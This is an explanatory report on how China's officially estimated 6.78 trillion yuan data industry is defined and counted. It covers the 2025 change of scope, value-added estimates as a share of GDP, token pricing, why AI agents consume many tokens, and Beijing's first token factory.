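# China's 6.78 trillion yuan data industry and its role in AI

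## The 2026 report and China's policy on data

On 28 August 2026 the National Institute of Data Development, a Chinese government research institute, published the *China Data Industry Development Report (2026)*. It released the report in Guiyang, the capital of Guizhou province in southwest China, on the opening day of the China International Big Data Industry Expo. The institute valued the country's data industry at 6.78 trillion yuan in 2025, about $1 trillion, as Xinhua reported in *China's data economy hits 6.78 trln yuan amid AI boom* (2026). That was 15.7 percent more than in 2024. "Data industry" is an official Chinese category for businesses that collect, process, store, sell, apply or protect data, and it includes much software.

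The institute's other main claim is that artificial intelligence is bringing new services. Its director, Hu Jianbo, said that token services and other new kinds of business were emerging faster, according to *Data emerging as accelerator of AI, innovation, report says* (Yin and Liu, 2026). A token service sells access to AI models by the amount of text or other data they process. The institute traced the growth to AI agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps and call on a model at each one. Its report counted more than 3,400 patents granted for agents in 2025, with growth more than twice as fast as the year before, according to the Xinhua article *新华鲜报丨6.78万亿元 我国数据产业稳健增长* (高 and 向, 2026). The institute also found investors especially active in firms that work on large language models, simulated data and AI for robots. Patents are weak evidence of sales, and investment is only slightly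 better evidence. Xinhua gave the output of token services only as part of a much larger total.

The institute belongs to the National Data Administration (NDA), the government agency for data policy, which Xinhua sometimes calls the National Data Bureau. The NDA answers to the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning ministry. The NDA announced the institute's founding on 25 April 2025. Digital Policy Alert, in *National Data Development Research Institute was established under National Data Administration*, lists its duties as research, policy proposals, the evaluation of major projects, and help with building datasets and with platforms that monitor computing power.

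The NDA also hosted the expo, which the Guizhou government organized, Zhang (张, 2026) reported in *国家数据局：鼓励基于词元应用的商业模式创新，探索词元交易等新型交易模式*, an account of the agency's July press conference. The year's theme was the token as a new way to release the value of data. So when the institute announced the rise of token services at the expo, its parent agency had already made tokens the theme.

### From a camera image to a paid service

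The official definition of the data industry dates from December 2024, when the NDRC, the NDA and four other bodies issued *关于促进数据产业高质量发展的指导意见*, a guideline on developing the industry (国家发展改革委, 2024). The guideline defines it as an emerging industry that uses information technology to turn data into products and services and to get them circulated and used. Its activities include data collection, storage, computing, trading, development and security, as well as building infrastructure.

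Gao and Xiang opened their article with AI inspection on a factory line, where software passes or rejects a product within milliseconds. Suppose a maker of metal parts wants such a system. Cameras above the line photograph every part, and a network sends the pictures to storage along with the time and machine number. The factory now has a large collection of raw records. Some pictures are blurred, some show an empty conveyor belt, and nearly all the rest show parts without defects.

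Technicians then clean the data by discarding useless pictures, removing duplicates, correcting wrong times and converting everything to one format. Next, experienced inspectors label each picture to show whether the part is sound, scratched or cracked, and outline any defect. The result is a dataset, a collection organized so that a program can use it. The NDA uses the term "high-quality dataset" for data that has been cleaned, organized and, where needed, labeled for training or testing AI. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *The People's Republic of Data* (2026), an official standard for grading such datasets also requires the data to be technically usable for training, need little further preparation, and measurably improve a model's performance.

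The last condition is the hardest to meet. If one part in 10,000 has a crack, a million pictures contain only about a hundred cracks, and adding another million pictures of undamaged parts may improve a model very little.

In training, software shows the model a picture, compares its answer with the inspector's label, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. It repeats this many thousands of times. The engineers hold back some labeled pictures and later use them to measure how many cracked parts the model misses and how many good ones it rejects. Once the system is running on the line, the inspectors can label its mistakes for the next round of training. Yu Ying, deputy head of the NDA, called this kind of loop a "data flywheel" at the July press conference.

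A state-backed group in Guizhou has built something similar for robots. He Xinghui's article in Science and Technology Daily, *“数据创造价值”正从宏观叙事走向务实落地* (何, 2026), describes a "data factory" with six realistic settings, including a home and a shop. Robots practice there, and the group labels and cleans the records of their movements, trains models on those records, and deploys the models in the same settings.

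The NDRC and its partners sorted data firms into six kinds, and all six could earn money from the factory's pictures of metal parts: one develops the pictures as a resource, one supplies the technology for collecting and processing them, one brokers their sale or checks that it is legal, one builds the inspection system, one protects the data, and one runs the computers and networks. The factory might buy the finished system, pay a yearly fee, or pay for each use of a model running on another company's machines, which the guideline encourages under the name "model as a service."

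Suppliers of large general-purpose models usually charge for such use by the token. A token, *ciyuan* in official Chinese, is a small piece of text or other data that an AI model reads or writes. It may be a word or part of a word, or it may represent a small patch of a picture. A large model inspecting a photograph would take in the image as tokens and produce its answer as tokens, and the supplier would charge for both. The supplier of a small model built only to find cracks may not count tokens, so the number of tokens sold is a poor guide to how much AI a factory uses.

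He Xinghui compared tokens with the units on an electricity or gas meter, which turn something invisible into something that people can price and trade. The comparison is useful but limited, because a kilowatt-hour is the same whichever power station produced it, while tokens have no common standard of measurement and pricing yet, according to Xinhuanet (新华网, 2026), in *财经聚焦｜“词元”何以成数博会热词*. A model can also use many tokens on a wrong answer, and Wei Tao, a vice president of the technology company Ant Group, was among several guests at the expo who warned that token volume is not the same as business value (新华网, 2026).

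### Policy from 2019 to 2026

The factory's pictures also raise the legal question of who may sell them and who gets the money. The manufacturer took them, but they may show a customer's design, and a labeling company has added its own work. Much of China's data policy since 2019 has been aimed at answering such questions and then getting firms to act on the answers.

In 2019 China added data to its official list of factors of production, which are inputs to the economy such as land, labor and capital. Xinhua calls China the first country to do so. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, often dates the step to 2020 but says it was taken in stages. The Communist Party's Central Committee included data in a longer list in 2019, and in April 2020 the committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, made it the fifth factor beside land, labor, capital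 and technology. The government's five-year plan had treated data as a "basic strategic resource" since 2016, with an emphasis on sharing public data, meaning data held by government bodies and public services. The new status went further by committing officials to work out how firms should value and exchange data.

Data is unusual on the list because two firms can train models on the same pictures at once, whereas they cannot plough the same field at once. This makes sharing attractive to planners but risky for owners, who can lose control of a dataset once someone copies it.

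China set rules for controlling data before it set rules for trading it. In 2021, while regulators were cracking down on the large internet companies, it passed a Data Security Law and a Personal Information Protection Law. The U.S. commission argues that Beijing made room for selling data only once it had the legal means to oversee the sellers. The order of events supports this argument, though the commission's reading deserves some caution because the commission treats data as an object of rivalry between the two countries.

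In December 2022 the Central Committee and the State Council issued a policy known as the "Twenty Data Measures," which covered property rights, trading, the division of revenue and governance. Government-backed data exchanges had struggled, partly because they lacked such rules. The measures led to ownership being divided into separate rights, which officials later defined in *数据产权登记工作指引（试行）* (2026), trial guidelines for registering them. The right to hold data allows a party to keep lawfully obtained data or have someone else keep it. The right to use data allows a party to process and analyze it, either to improve its own operations or to create new data. The right to operate data allows a party to provide it to others, for example by sale or license. A manufacturer could thus keep its pictures, let a developer train on them, and leave the licensing to a third firm. Under the guidelines,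 a registration body checks where the data came from and what rights the applicant has, then issues a certificate. The aim is to make trading cheaper, presumably because each buyer would have less to investigate.

The next problem was that no single agency was in charge. The State Council proposed the NDA in March 2023 as a body ranking just below a ministry, according to *China Reveals Plan to Establish a National Data Bureau* (2023) on the legal blog Inside Privacy. The agency opened on 25 October that year. It took over work that the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator) and the NDRC had divided, as SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, reported at the time.

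Two months later the new agency and 16 other bodies completed the "Data Factor X" plan for 2024 to 2026. The X is a multiplication sign, because data is meant to raise the output of other industries that use it. The National Data Administration's *Three-Year Action Plan for "Data Factor of Production ×"* (2024) listed three difficulties: poor-quality data, obstacles to its circulation, and undeveloped uses. It proposed remedies industry by industry. In freight, for instance, it called for carriers to share waybills, insurance records and tracking data, so that a shipper could hand over goods once and pay once even if the journey involved both rail and sea.

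The plan also set a goal of more than 300 model uses of data by the end of 2026. By July of that year, the NDA had published 417 typical cases and 760 guides to particular uses, according to Yu. This is nominally well past the goal, but a guide describes what a firm could do with data, so the number of guides doesn't show how many firms did it or what they gained.

Data Factor X was mainly about the industries that use data, while the guideline of December 2024 was about the firms that supply it. The guideline encouraged large industrial and internet companies to set up separate data businesses, and asked them to make data, algorithms and computing power easier for small firms to obtain. It also promised funding for suitable projects, called for more training of specialists, and set a growth target for the whole industry.

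At the end of December 2025, Liu Liehong, the head of the NDA, named 2026 the year for "releasing" the value of data, Gao (高, 2025) reported in *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB*. The task had changed because China already had data rights, a data agency and plans, but too little data was moving between those who had it and those who could use it. *'Digital China' the priority for 2026* (Fan, 2026) lists the NDA's aims for the year as clearer channels for circulation, more activity among buyers and sellers, and a unified national market.

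In July, Yu gave a first account of progress, saying that more than 40,000 organizations had connected to the national data infrastructure and were offering over 60,000 products. Since the end of 2025, she said, the number of organizations had grown tenfold and the number of products fourfold. These figures cover what is on offer, and the U.S. commission, writing in August, still found that private firms were hesitant to take part and that much of the data was of poor quality.

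### Why the promoter also does the counting

The NDA exists in part to make the data industry grow, and its own institute measured the growth. This arrangement follows from the policy, because a growth target is only useful if someone measures progress. In the same guideline that set the target, the six bodies called for closer monitoring of the industry's performance. They also defined the industry, grouping firms by what they do with data, so software companies, cloud operators, brokers and security firms can all belong. Someone has to decide which firms count and how much of their business to include, and the NDA is an obvious candidate because it helped write the definition.

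The NDA has legal powers for some of this work. It set the rules for a national survey of data resources in *全国数据资源统计调查制度* (国家数据局, 2025), and the National Bureau of Statistics approved them. The survey is based on China's Statistics Law, which requires government bodies, companies and other respondents to supply truthful and complete information on time. CGTN (2026) reported that, according to the 2025 edition of the resulting National Data Resources Survey Report, China produced 52.26 zettabytes (52.26 trillion gigabytes) of data that year, 27.28 percent more than in 2024.

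That survey report gives amounts of data, whereas the 6.78 trillion yuan is an amount of money, which Hu presented at the expo as an estimate. His institute is also involved in the industry. In 2025 it helped write the guidelines on building high-quality datasets, which SESEC reported were released at the previous year's expo.

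## What the 6.78 trillion yuan counts

Gao and Xiang reported that the institute puts the data industry at 5.06 trillion yuan in 2023, 5.86 trillion in 2024 and 6.78 trillion in 2025, which is Hu's figure. These totals imply growth of 15.8 percent in 2024 and 15.7 percent in 2025, consistent with the published rate. Eastern China produced 5.23 trillion yuan of the 2025 total, or 77 percent, and the rest of the country, including Guizhou, produced 1.55 trillion.

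The institute also counted 482,000 data firms at the end of 2025, 17.9 percent more than a year earlier. Average output per firm fell slightly, from about 14.3 million yuan to 14.1 million (about $2.1 million), so on these figures all of the industry's growth in 2025 came from having more firms.

Some of the newcomers must be start-ups, but others may be older companies that now qualify. Wang Jian, Xu Hao, Wei Wei and colleagues (2026), who work at a data company in Beijing, found in *数据产业的发展特点、模式和培育策略研究* that most firms that build data applications came out of software development, systems integration or IT maintenance. They also found that data service firms include law and accounting practices that have started to appraise data or help clients enter it in their books. When such a company joins the count, its output raises the total even if its sales have not changed.

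Wang and colleagues also cite figures showing that about two-thirds of data firms have less than 10 million yuan in registered capital, the sum that owners commit to a company. The median for firms still in business is 5 million yuan. A small number of large companies probably accounts for much of the 6.78 trillion yuan.

### Firms and products in the total

The Data Industry Map (2025), which the institute compiled with several universities and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is the closest thing to a public list of the industry's companies. SESEC reported that it sorts 2,220 companies into the six types set out in the December 2024 guideline. The table gives SESEC's numbers beside descriptions drawn from Wang and colleagues.

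| Kind of firm | Number in the map | Typical business |
|---|---|---|
| Application | 531 | Products for one industry, such as health care or finance |
| Technology | 474 | Tools for storing, processing and combining data, and for sharing it safely |
| Resource | 436 | Data that others lack; many are internet platforms or the leading firms of older industries |
| Service | 430 | Appraisal, compliance and accounting advice, some of which requires a professional license |
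| Infrastructure | 195 | Shared systems through which data can circulate, such as blockchains |
| Security | 154 | Isolation, encryption and identity checks |

The map covers about 0.5% of the firms that the NDA counted at the time. It is a guide for investors and officials, and a firm's place on it does not indicate how much the firm produces.

The institute broke down output value by product. Data-related software products and data resource products together accounted for 4.99 trillion yuan, 73.6 percent of the total, according to Xinhua's *China's data economy hits 6.78tr yuan amid AI boom* (2026). The software includes AI applications, and the data resource products include token services. Xinhua gave only a combined figure for the two groups, as did Yin and Liu, so data resource products might be worth 3 trillion yuan or 300 billion. The missing split is unfortunate because data resource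 products are the closest to what most people would call selling data. The remaining 1.79 trillion yuan presumably covers infrastructure, security and professional services.

The full report and its method are hard to find, and the institute may not have published them. It is unclear from press coverage whether the total comes from company accounts, tax records, a survey or a model, or how the institute treats a company that does several things. Suppose a software firm has annual sales of 100 million yuan, including 30 million from data tools. Counting by product would add 30 million yuan to the industry total, while counting by firm would add 100 million. With hundreds of thousands of converted software and service companies on the list, the choice could change the total by trillions of yuan.

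The institute could not have taken the total from the national survey of data resources, which measures amounts of data, not sales. It also could not easily have added up local totals. In an article submitted in August 2025, Wang and colleagues wrote that most local governments had a system for certifying "big data" companies but did not know how many data firms they had under the new definition. Shandong, Hubei, Guizhou and Shenzhen had issued their own standards for assessing firms. Shanghai counted about 1,200 "core" data firms with a combined size of more than 380 billion yuan, or about 317 million each, over 20 times the national average. Shanghai's "core" category is evidently much narrower than the category used in the national count.

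### The change of scope in 2025

In May 2025 the published figure was still "over 2 trillion" yuan. CCTV's *2030年我国数据产业规模将达7.5万亿元* (2025) reported it from a data security conference on 17 May, along with a count of more than 190,000 firms and a forecast of 7.5 trillion yuan by 2030. On 14 August Liu Liehong told a press conference that the industry had reached 5.86 trillion yuan by the end of 2024 and had more than 400,000 firms, according to People's Daily's *China's data industry more than doubles in market size during 2021-2025 period* (2025). By the end of August the forecast for 2030 had risen to more than 13 trillion yuan, according to GMT8 Press's *In 2030, it is estimated that the scale of China's data industry* (2025). GMT8 Press credited the National Bureau of Statistics, which is probably a mistranslation of the NDA's name.

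No industry grows that much in three months. The old forecast helps to date the old figure. CCTV said the forecast assumed growth of at least 20 percent a year, and at exactly that rate 2.1 trillion yuan in 2023 would become 7.5 trillion in 2030. If the starting year was 2024, the starting figure would have to be about 2.5 trillion. The institute's series has 5.06 trillion for 2023 and 5.86 trillion for 2024, so the new count is roughly 2.3 or 2.4 times the old one for the same year. The number of firms also roughly doubled.

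Liu said in August that the industry had grown 117 percent since the end of 2020. This implies a size of about 2.7 trillion yuan in 2020, more than the old count seems to have given for 2023 or 2024. Someone must have recalculated the earlier years on the wider scope, which was the right thing to do and makes growth within the new series more believable. Figures from the old and new series aren't comparable. Comparing the 6.78 trillion yuan for 2025 with the 2 trillion figure from that May would wrongly suggest that the industry had tripled. On the new scope, growth of only 11 percent in 2026 would take the industry past the old forecast for 2030.

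Officials do not seem to have explained the change. The most likely cause is that the new institute applied the guideline's definition and counted all six kinds of firm. China Daily's *每日一词 | 数据产业 data industry* (2025) attributes the 5.86 trillion to the institute's research, as does Asia News Network's *China's industrial upgrade pivots to digital tech*. The dates fit, since the definition was issued in December, the institute opened in April and the new series appeared in August. This sequence would also explain why CCTV was still using the old number in May, five months after the guideline, when the institute was only three weeks old. This is inference, though, and a different data source could have had the same effect as a wider definition.

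### Growth and the official target

The December 2024 guideline calls for the industry to grow by more than 15 percent a year through 2029. If the base is 2024's 5.86 trillion yuan, the industry has to reach about 11.8 trillion yuan by then. Another year of 15 percent growth would bring it to 13.6 trillion, so the forecast of more than 13 trillion for 2030 adds little to the growth target.

Reported growth has stayed just above the 15 percent target. Growth of exactly 15 percent in 2025 would have brought the industry to 6.74 trillion yuan, about 40 billion yuan, or 0.6 percent, below the figure the institute announced. The margin in 2024 was also about 40 billion yuan.

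China Daily's *China to boost high-quality development of data industry* (2024) reports that the government released the guideline on 30 December 2024, so an innocent explanation is that the planners may have set the target to match that year's growth. But an estimate of this kind can easily be wrong by more than 0.6 percent, so the figures are consistent with growth in the mid-teens but too rough to establish that the industry met a target that the institute's parent agency helped to set.

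China Daily reported that the NDA and other agencies, in a guideline that was apparently the Data Factor X plan, expected annual growth to exceed 20 percent by the end of 2026. Growth of 15.7 percent falls well short of that earlier aim. The comparison is a little unfair because the aim was for the more narrowly defined industry, which may have been growing faster.

The wider industry's growth has slowed. It averaged 23 percent a year between 2020, when the implied total was 2.7 trillion yuan, and 2023, when it was 5.06 trillion, but was less than 16 percent in each of the two years since. The slower rate is plausible for an industry made up largely of software. China's software revenue rose 80 percent between 2020 and 2024, according to China Daily's August 2025 article, or about 16 percent a year. The data industry averaged 21 percent over the same four years and has since slowed to about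 software's rate in that period.

### Output value and value added

The 6.78 trillion yuan is an output value. Wang Wei, who heads the institute's data resources department, used the Chinese term for total output value when discussing the industry in CCTV News' *中国数据产业规模超6万亿元* (2026). Output value is the total value of what firms produce, including the inputs they bought from other firms. Value added excludes those inputs, leaving wages, taxes, profits and equipment depreciation. GDP is the sum of value added across the economy, so dividing 6.78 trillion yuan by GDP would give a misleading share.

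The system for inspecting metal parts shows the difference. Suppose a cloud company buys 1 million yuan of electricity and sells 3 million yuan of computing, 1 million to a labeling company and 2 million to a software developer. The labeling company cleans and labels the factory's pictures and charges the developer 3 million. The developer sells the finished system to the factory for 10 million.

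The three companies have a combined output value of 16 million yuan: 3 million for the cloud company, 3 million for the labeling company and 10 million for the developer. But the factory paid only 10 million, which already covers the labeling and the computing. A company's value added is its output value minus what it bought. The cloud company added 2 million, the labeling company 2 million and the developer 5 million. The total, 9 million, equals the final price minus the cost of electricity, the only input from outside the data industry.

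If the developer bought the labeling company and did the work in-house, output value would fall to 13 million yuan because one company would no longer bill the other, but value added would still be 9 million. Splitting a company has the opposite effect on output value, which matters for policy. The December 2024 guideline encourages large companies to set up separate data businesses, and Wang and colleagues advise local governments to have state-owned firms turn their IT departments into data companies. When a department becomes a company, it starts to bill its former parent, so the country gains a data firm and its data industry's output value rises, even if the same people do the same work.

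Estimating the industry's value added requires a ratio of value added to revenue from a comparable industry. The best official candidate is the "core industries of the digital economy," which cover businesses that supply digital technology, products and services or depend entirely on them. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Communiqué on the Fifth National Economic Census (No. 6)* (2024) gives their 2023 revenue, and the bureau's *Value Added of China's Core Industries of Digital Economy* (2025) gives their value added for the same year.

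| Group, 2023 | Revenue (trillion yuan) | Value added (trillion yuan) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making digital products | 20.48 | 4.31 | 21% |
| Digital product services | 4.18 | 0.40 | 10% |
| Applying digital technology | 14.04 | 5.56 | 40% |
| Industries driven by digital factors | 9.74 | 2.47 | 25% |
| All core industries | 48.45 | 12.76 | 26% |

Factories that assemble phones and computers buy many parts, so their ratio is low. The group that applies digital technology has a ratio of 40 percent because it includes software companies, which mostly pay programmers. Electronics shops and wholesalers lower the ratio of the "product services" group to 10 percent.

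The data industry's 6.78 trillion yuan of output contains about 1.8 trillion yuan of value added at the overall ratio of 26 percent, or about 2.7 trillion at the 40 percent typical of software. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *中华人民共和国2025年国民经济和社会发展统计公报* (2026) gives a preliminary figure of 140.19 trillion yuan for China's 2025 GDP, so the industry's value added is between 1.3 and 1.9 percent of GDP. Dividing output by GDP would give 4.8 percent. Applying the software ratio to the 4.99 trillion yuan of software and data resource products and the 25 percent ratio to the rest gives a reasonable middle estimate of 2.4 trillion yuan, or 1.7 percent of GDP.

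The method has some weaknesses. The ratios are somewhat too high because the value added covers every economic unit resident in China, while the census revenue covers only corporate enterprises. Revenue also differs from output value, especially for traders, whose revenue includes the full price of goods they resell. The ratios are also two years older than the output they are applied to. These weaknesses are unlikely to push the result outside 1 to 2 percent of GDP.

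An industry of that size would still be a large part of China's digital sector. It would equal between a ninth and a sixth of the value added of information and communications technology in 2025, which PHBS Think Tank (2026), a research group at Peking University, estimated at 15.9 trillion yuan. Official figures for 2024 give about the same proportion. *Value Added of China's Core Industries of the Digital Economy* (National Bureau of Statistics of China, 2025) puts those industries at 14.09 trillion yuan, or 10.5 percent of GDP.

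These statistics also allow a rough check on growth. From 2023 to 2024, the value added of the group that applies digital technology rose by about 11 percent, unadjusted for prices, while the data industry's output rose by 15.8 percent. The data industry may well be the faster-growing part of the sector, but the gap could also reflect existing companies being newly counted as part of the industry. Without the institute's list of firms, there is no way to tell how much each factor contributed.

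### The share that belongs to AI

Wang Wei told CCTV News that data products and services "highly related" to AI made up more than 70 percent of the industry's output value and had become the main force behind its growth. He was probably referring to the 73.6 percent that comes from data-related software and data resource products. If so, he counted everything in those two groups as highly related to AI.

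The NDA's Digital China Development Report, published in April 2026, put the core AI industry at just over 1.2 trillion yuan, according to Xinhua's *Report shows China leads in AI patents, digital economy booms* (2026). That is about a quarter of the 4.99 trillion yuan of "highly related" products. Assuming that both figures measure output, nearly 3.8 trillion yuan of the products that Wang Wei described come from businesses that the NDA leaves out of the core AI industry. Even if the core AI industry lay entirely within the data industry, it would make up only 18 percent of the total, and some of it, such as the making of AI chips, presumably lies outside.

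His phrase is loose enough to cover them. An accounting program with a chat assistant is related to AI, and so is a database that a bank uses mainly for payments but might one day use to train a model. A company that labels pictures may sell no AI but exist only because of it, so a fair count would extend somewhat beyond the core industry. But it would be hard to reach 70 percent without including a lot of ordinary software.

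Showing that AI drives the industry's growth would require growth rates for each group of products. The institute's published totals offer little support for the claim. Zhang Ping'an, the chairman of Huawei Cloud, said at the expo that China's token consumption had grown more than 1,000-fold in two years, Yin and Liu reported. Over roughly the same period, the data industry's growth rate went from 15.8 to 15.7 percent. This steady rate doesn't rule out a large effect from AI, because token prices have fallen and sales of AI products may have risen while older software stagnated. But if token services and AI applications already made up most of the industry, the increase in token use should have changed the growth rate by more than a tenth of a point. The simplest explanation is that AI products were still a modest part of the total in 2025, and token revenue a very small one.

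### Narrower measures and the case for a broad one

Trade in data itself is small by comparison. Liu Liehong put transactions in China's data market at more than 160 billion yuan in 2024, up more than 30 percent, according to the Fujian provincial government (2025). That is less than 3 percent of the 5.86 trillion yuan that the institute reported for the data industry that year. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission found that by December 2025, 136 companies listed on China's domestic stock markets had recorded a combined 3.8 billion yuan of data assets in their accounts. This figure measures assets held at one point in time, whereas the others are yearly totals. It is low partly because accounting rules make recording data optional and value it at what it cost to create.

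International comparisons depend heavily on the measure used. A page on the website of the State Council of China cites industry data that put China's data transactions at 87.68 billion yuan in 2022, or 13.4 percent of the global data market. That implies a global market of about 650 billion yuan. The institute's figure for China alone in the following year is nearly eight times as large. The 6.78 trillion yuan can be compared with another country's figure only if someone applies the same six categories there. Comparing it with a foreign estimate of data sales would make China's industry look far larger only because the definition is broader.

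Estimates of the whole digital economy, which includes other industries' use of digital technology, vary in the same way. PHBS Think Tank put its value added at 34.4 trillion yuan in 2025, or 24.5 percent of GDP. Liu expected around 49 trillion for the same year, about 35 percent of GDP, according to Asia News Network. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, put the figure higher still for 2024, at 59.2 trillion yuan, or 43.8 percent of GDP, in *中国数字经济发展研究报告（2025年）* (2026). Researchers disagree about how much output to count from businesses that are only partly digital, such as a farm that buys a drone or a bank that automates its lending.

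One argument for a broad definition is that few companies make money by selling raw data. In the metal parts example, the factory pays for an inspection system, and the pictures that made the system possible may never be priced separately. A count of data sales would miss the developer and the cloud company, and perhaps the labeling too if the developer did it in-house. Officials who want to know whether data is useful to the economy have good reason to look at the products that contain it. The broad definition also lets them follow the whole supply chain, where a shortage of, say, security firms could hold back everyone else.

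Even the broad definition leaves out data that firms produce and use themselves. A retailer that studies its own customers may gain a great deal without selling a data product or appearing on any list of data firms. Zhu Facang, Shi Qiule, Su Weihua and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this in *国民账户体系视角下数据资产统计测度研究* by treating data as capital, like a machine that provides services for several years. They estimated the stock of data capital and the yearly services it provides, and found that both grew much faster than GDP. In their growth accounts for 2020 to 2022, data, research, and computing and communications equipment together had an average contribution rate of 54.57 percent, so that figure is not the contribution of data alone. Still, their approach is a more direct way to study what data does for the economy than counting the output of software companies.

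In a broad total, large, old businesses can hide what is happening to small, new ones. If sales of data resource products doubled from 300 billion yuan to 600 billion, they would add only about 5 percentage points to the growth of a 5.86 trillion yuan industry, and a weak year for ordinary software could cancel the gain. The institute could solve most of this problem without changing its definition by splitting the 4.99 trillion yuan into one figure for software and one for data resource products, with a separate line for token services.

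## Token services and Beijing's token factory

Token services bill by the token, but the supplier's costs differ between stages of the work, and those differences explain much about prices and the national statistics.

### From a request to a bill

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the customer's text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary and replaces each piece with a number. A Chinese character usually becomes one or two tokens and an English word about one, according to People's Daily (2026). So a 3,000-character fault report from the metal parts factory might come to 3,000 tokens with one supplier and 6,000 with another.

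The model then processes the prompt, a stage called prefill. It processes the tokens together, layer by layer, and stores intermediate results for each one to use when processing later tokens. Chips do this efficiently because they can work on thousands of tokens in parallel.

Writing the answer is slower. The model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again, so a 500-token answer takes about 500 rounds. In each round, the chips spend much of the time waiting for the model's internal numbers to arrive from memory. That is the main reason suppliers usually charge several times more for output than for input.

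Suppliers serve many users at once to spread the cost. Suppose a machine writes 50 tokens a second for a single user. With 100 users it might write 30 a second for each, or 3,000 in total, so each user waits longer but the cost per token falls by a factor of 60. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has often described this trade-off between total output and the speed of each reply, according to Huxiu's *Token正在成为AI经济学的新尺度，但我们还不会统计它* (2026). The electronics company Xiaomi has prioritized speed in a mode of its MiMo-V2.5-Pro model that writes more than 1,000 tokens a second.

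Suppliers can also reuse work when a prompt begins with exactly the same text as an earlier one, such as a company's standing instructions to its assistant. The system can then load the stored results instead of processing that text again. Many suppliers give a large discount on these cached tokens.

Software counts tokens as the customer uses them and deducts them from the customer's balance. Tongji University's *Explosive Demand Fuels “Token Economy”* describes a demonstration in which a company executive gave an agent two commands, and within about a minute the system displayed how many tokens the job had used.

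If a supplier charged 2 yuan per million tokens for input, 0.2 yuan for cached input and 8 yuan for output, an uncached 500-token question with a 500-token answer would cost 0.005 yuan.

### Why agents use so many tokens

An agent repeatedly searches, reads the context, runs other programs and takes in their results during a single task, according to Securities Times' *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿*. The model doesn't retain earlier calls, so the agent normally sends the whole history with each new call.

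Suppose an engineer at the factory asks an agent why one machine makes so many cracked parts. The agent starts with 2,000 tokens of instructions and makes 10 calls. Each call adds 1,000 tokens to the history, 200 written by the model and 800 from a maintenance log or sensor file. The model reads 2,000 tokens on the first call, 3,000 on the second and 11,000 on the last. In total it reads 65,000 tokens and writes 2,000, and the combined 67,000 is 67 times as many as in the chat. With 20 calls the total would be 234,000, because the model rereads the instructions and the whole history on each call.

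This is consistent with an estimate by the Chinese financial group CITIC that an agent's task uses 10 to 100 times as many tokens as a normal chat. Shijie Wang cites that estimate in *The PRC's Token Economy Takes Shape* (2026), an article for the Jamestown Foundation, a research group in Washington. Wang also points to a craze in early 2026 for running the open-source agent OpenClaw around the clock.

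The bill grows much less than the token count. Of the 65,000 input tokens, 54,000 repeat text from earlier calls. If the supplier still has its stored results for that text, the whole task costs about 0.049 yuan, ten times as much as the chat. The average price per million tokens is 0.73 yuan for the agent and 5 yuan for the chat. So when customers move from chatting to agents, token counts rise much faster than revenue, even if no supplier changes its prices.

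According to Xing (2026), An Xiaopeng, a vice president of Alibaba Cloud, said at the Guiyang expo that agents used more tokens than people for the first time in February 2026, and five times as many by August.

### Beijing's first token factory

The Beijing Yihao ("No. 1") Token Factory opened on 10 June 2026 in Beijing E-Town, a development area on the edge of the capital. The servers in its first phase can process 1.4 trillion tokens a day, and the long-term goal is 10 trillion, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's First Token Factory Officially Put into Operation* (2026).

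A conventional computing center mainly rents out its chips. The customer has to install a model, tune it to run efficiently and pay for the chips even when nobody is using them. A token factory runs the models itself and sells the tokens (China Daily, 2026). The customer needs less expertise and pays only for use, while the operator takes on the risk of idle machines. The operator can reduce that risk by serving many customers whose busy hours differ.

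Dai Guohao, a co-founder of the AI infrastructure company Infinigence, gave Xing another argument for token factories. Demand for tokens is growing exponentially, he said, but the supply of computing power is growing only linearly, and much of it sits in separate clusters with different kinds of chips. Software that can spread one model's work across such clusters gets more tokens out of the same hardware. Dai's company works in this field, so he has an interest in the argument, but operators that buy whatever chips they can get do face the problem he describes.

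The factory is small by national standards. Its capacity works out at about 16 million tokens a second, or 0.3 percent of the 500 trillion tokens a day that officials reported for the whole country in June. Before releasing its GLM-5.3-Flash model, the Chinese developer Zhipu tested it on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. The test used more than 23 trillion tokens in less than a week, according to Huxiu, which averages more than 3 trillion a day, over twice the Beijing factory's capacity. Zhipu said it ran the whole test on Chinese-made chips.

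At 1 yuan per million tokens, the first phase would earn about 510 million yuan a year if it ran at full capacity. E-Town's AI industry has an output of more than 80 billion yuan, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's First Token Factory Reaches Daily Capacity of 1.4 Trillion Tokens* (2026). E-Town also subsidizes demand. It sets aside 100 million yuan a year for each of its computing, model and data voucher programs, and had awarded companies more than 126 million yuan by July. It is planning a hub that would give customers access to many models and computing centers through a single connection.

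### The four measures in the city's plan

In late September 2026 Beijing announced an action plan for the "token economy" covering 2026 to 2028. A city official, Zhang Jinrui, called it the first provincial-level policy devoted to the subject, according to Xinhua's *China rolls out "token factories" to drive AI economy* (2026). The plan calls for "world-class" token factories and a graded standard for judging them, based mainly on throughput capacity, time to first token, power usage effectiveness and cache hit rate. Xinhua reported no targets for these measures.

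Throughput capacity is the number of tokens a factory can process in a given time. The figure depends heavily on which tokens the operator counts. In the example of the cracked parts, the operator could count all 67,000 tokens, the 13,000 that remain without cached input, or only the 2,000 that the model generated. The city did not specify in its announcements which method the factory used for the 1.4 trillion figure.

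Time to first token is the wait between sending a request and seeing the answer begin. It includes any time in the queue and the time taken to read the prompt, so it gets longer when the factory is busy or the prompt is long. The city has given two differing accounts of the Beijing factory's published response times. In June the Beijing Municipal Government reported that half of all tasks "receive a response within six seconds" and 90 percent within ten. In July the city described the six-second tasks as "completed and delivered." Six seconds is quite good for a complete answer of several hundred tokens but slow for the first word of a chat reply, though that delay hardly matters to an agent working overnight.

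Beijing's digital economy plan for 2026 to 2030, *北京市“十五五”时期数字经济发展规划*, requires existing data centers to lower their power usage effectiveness (PUE) from 1.40 to below 1.35. PUE is a data center's total electricity use divided by the electricity that reaches its computing equipment. At a PUE of 1.40, cooling, lighting and losses take another 0.4 kilowatt-hours for each one the computers use.

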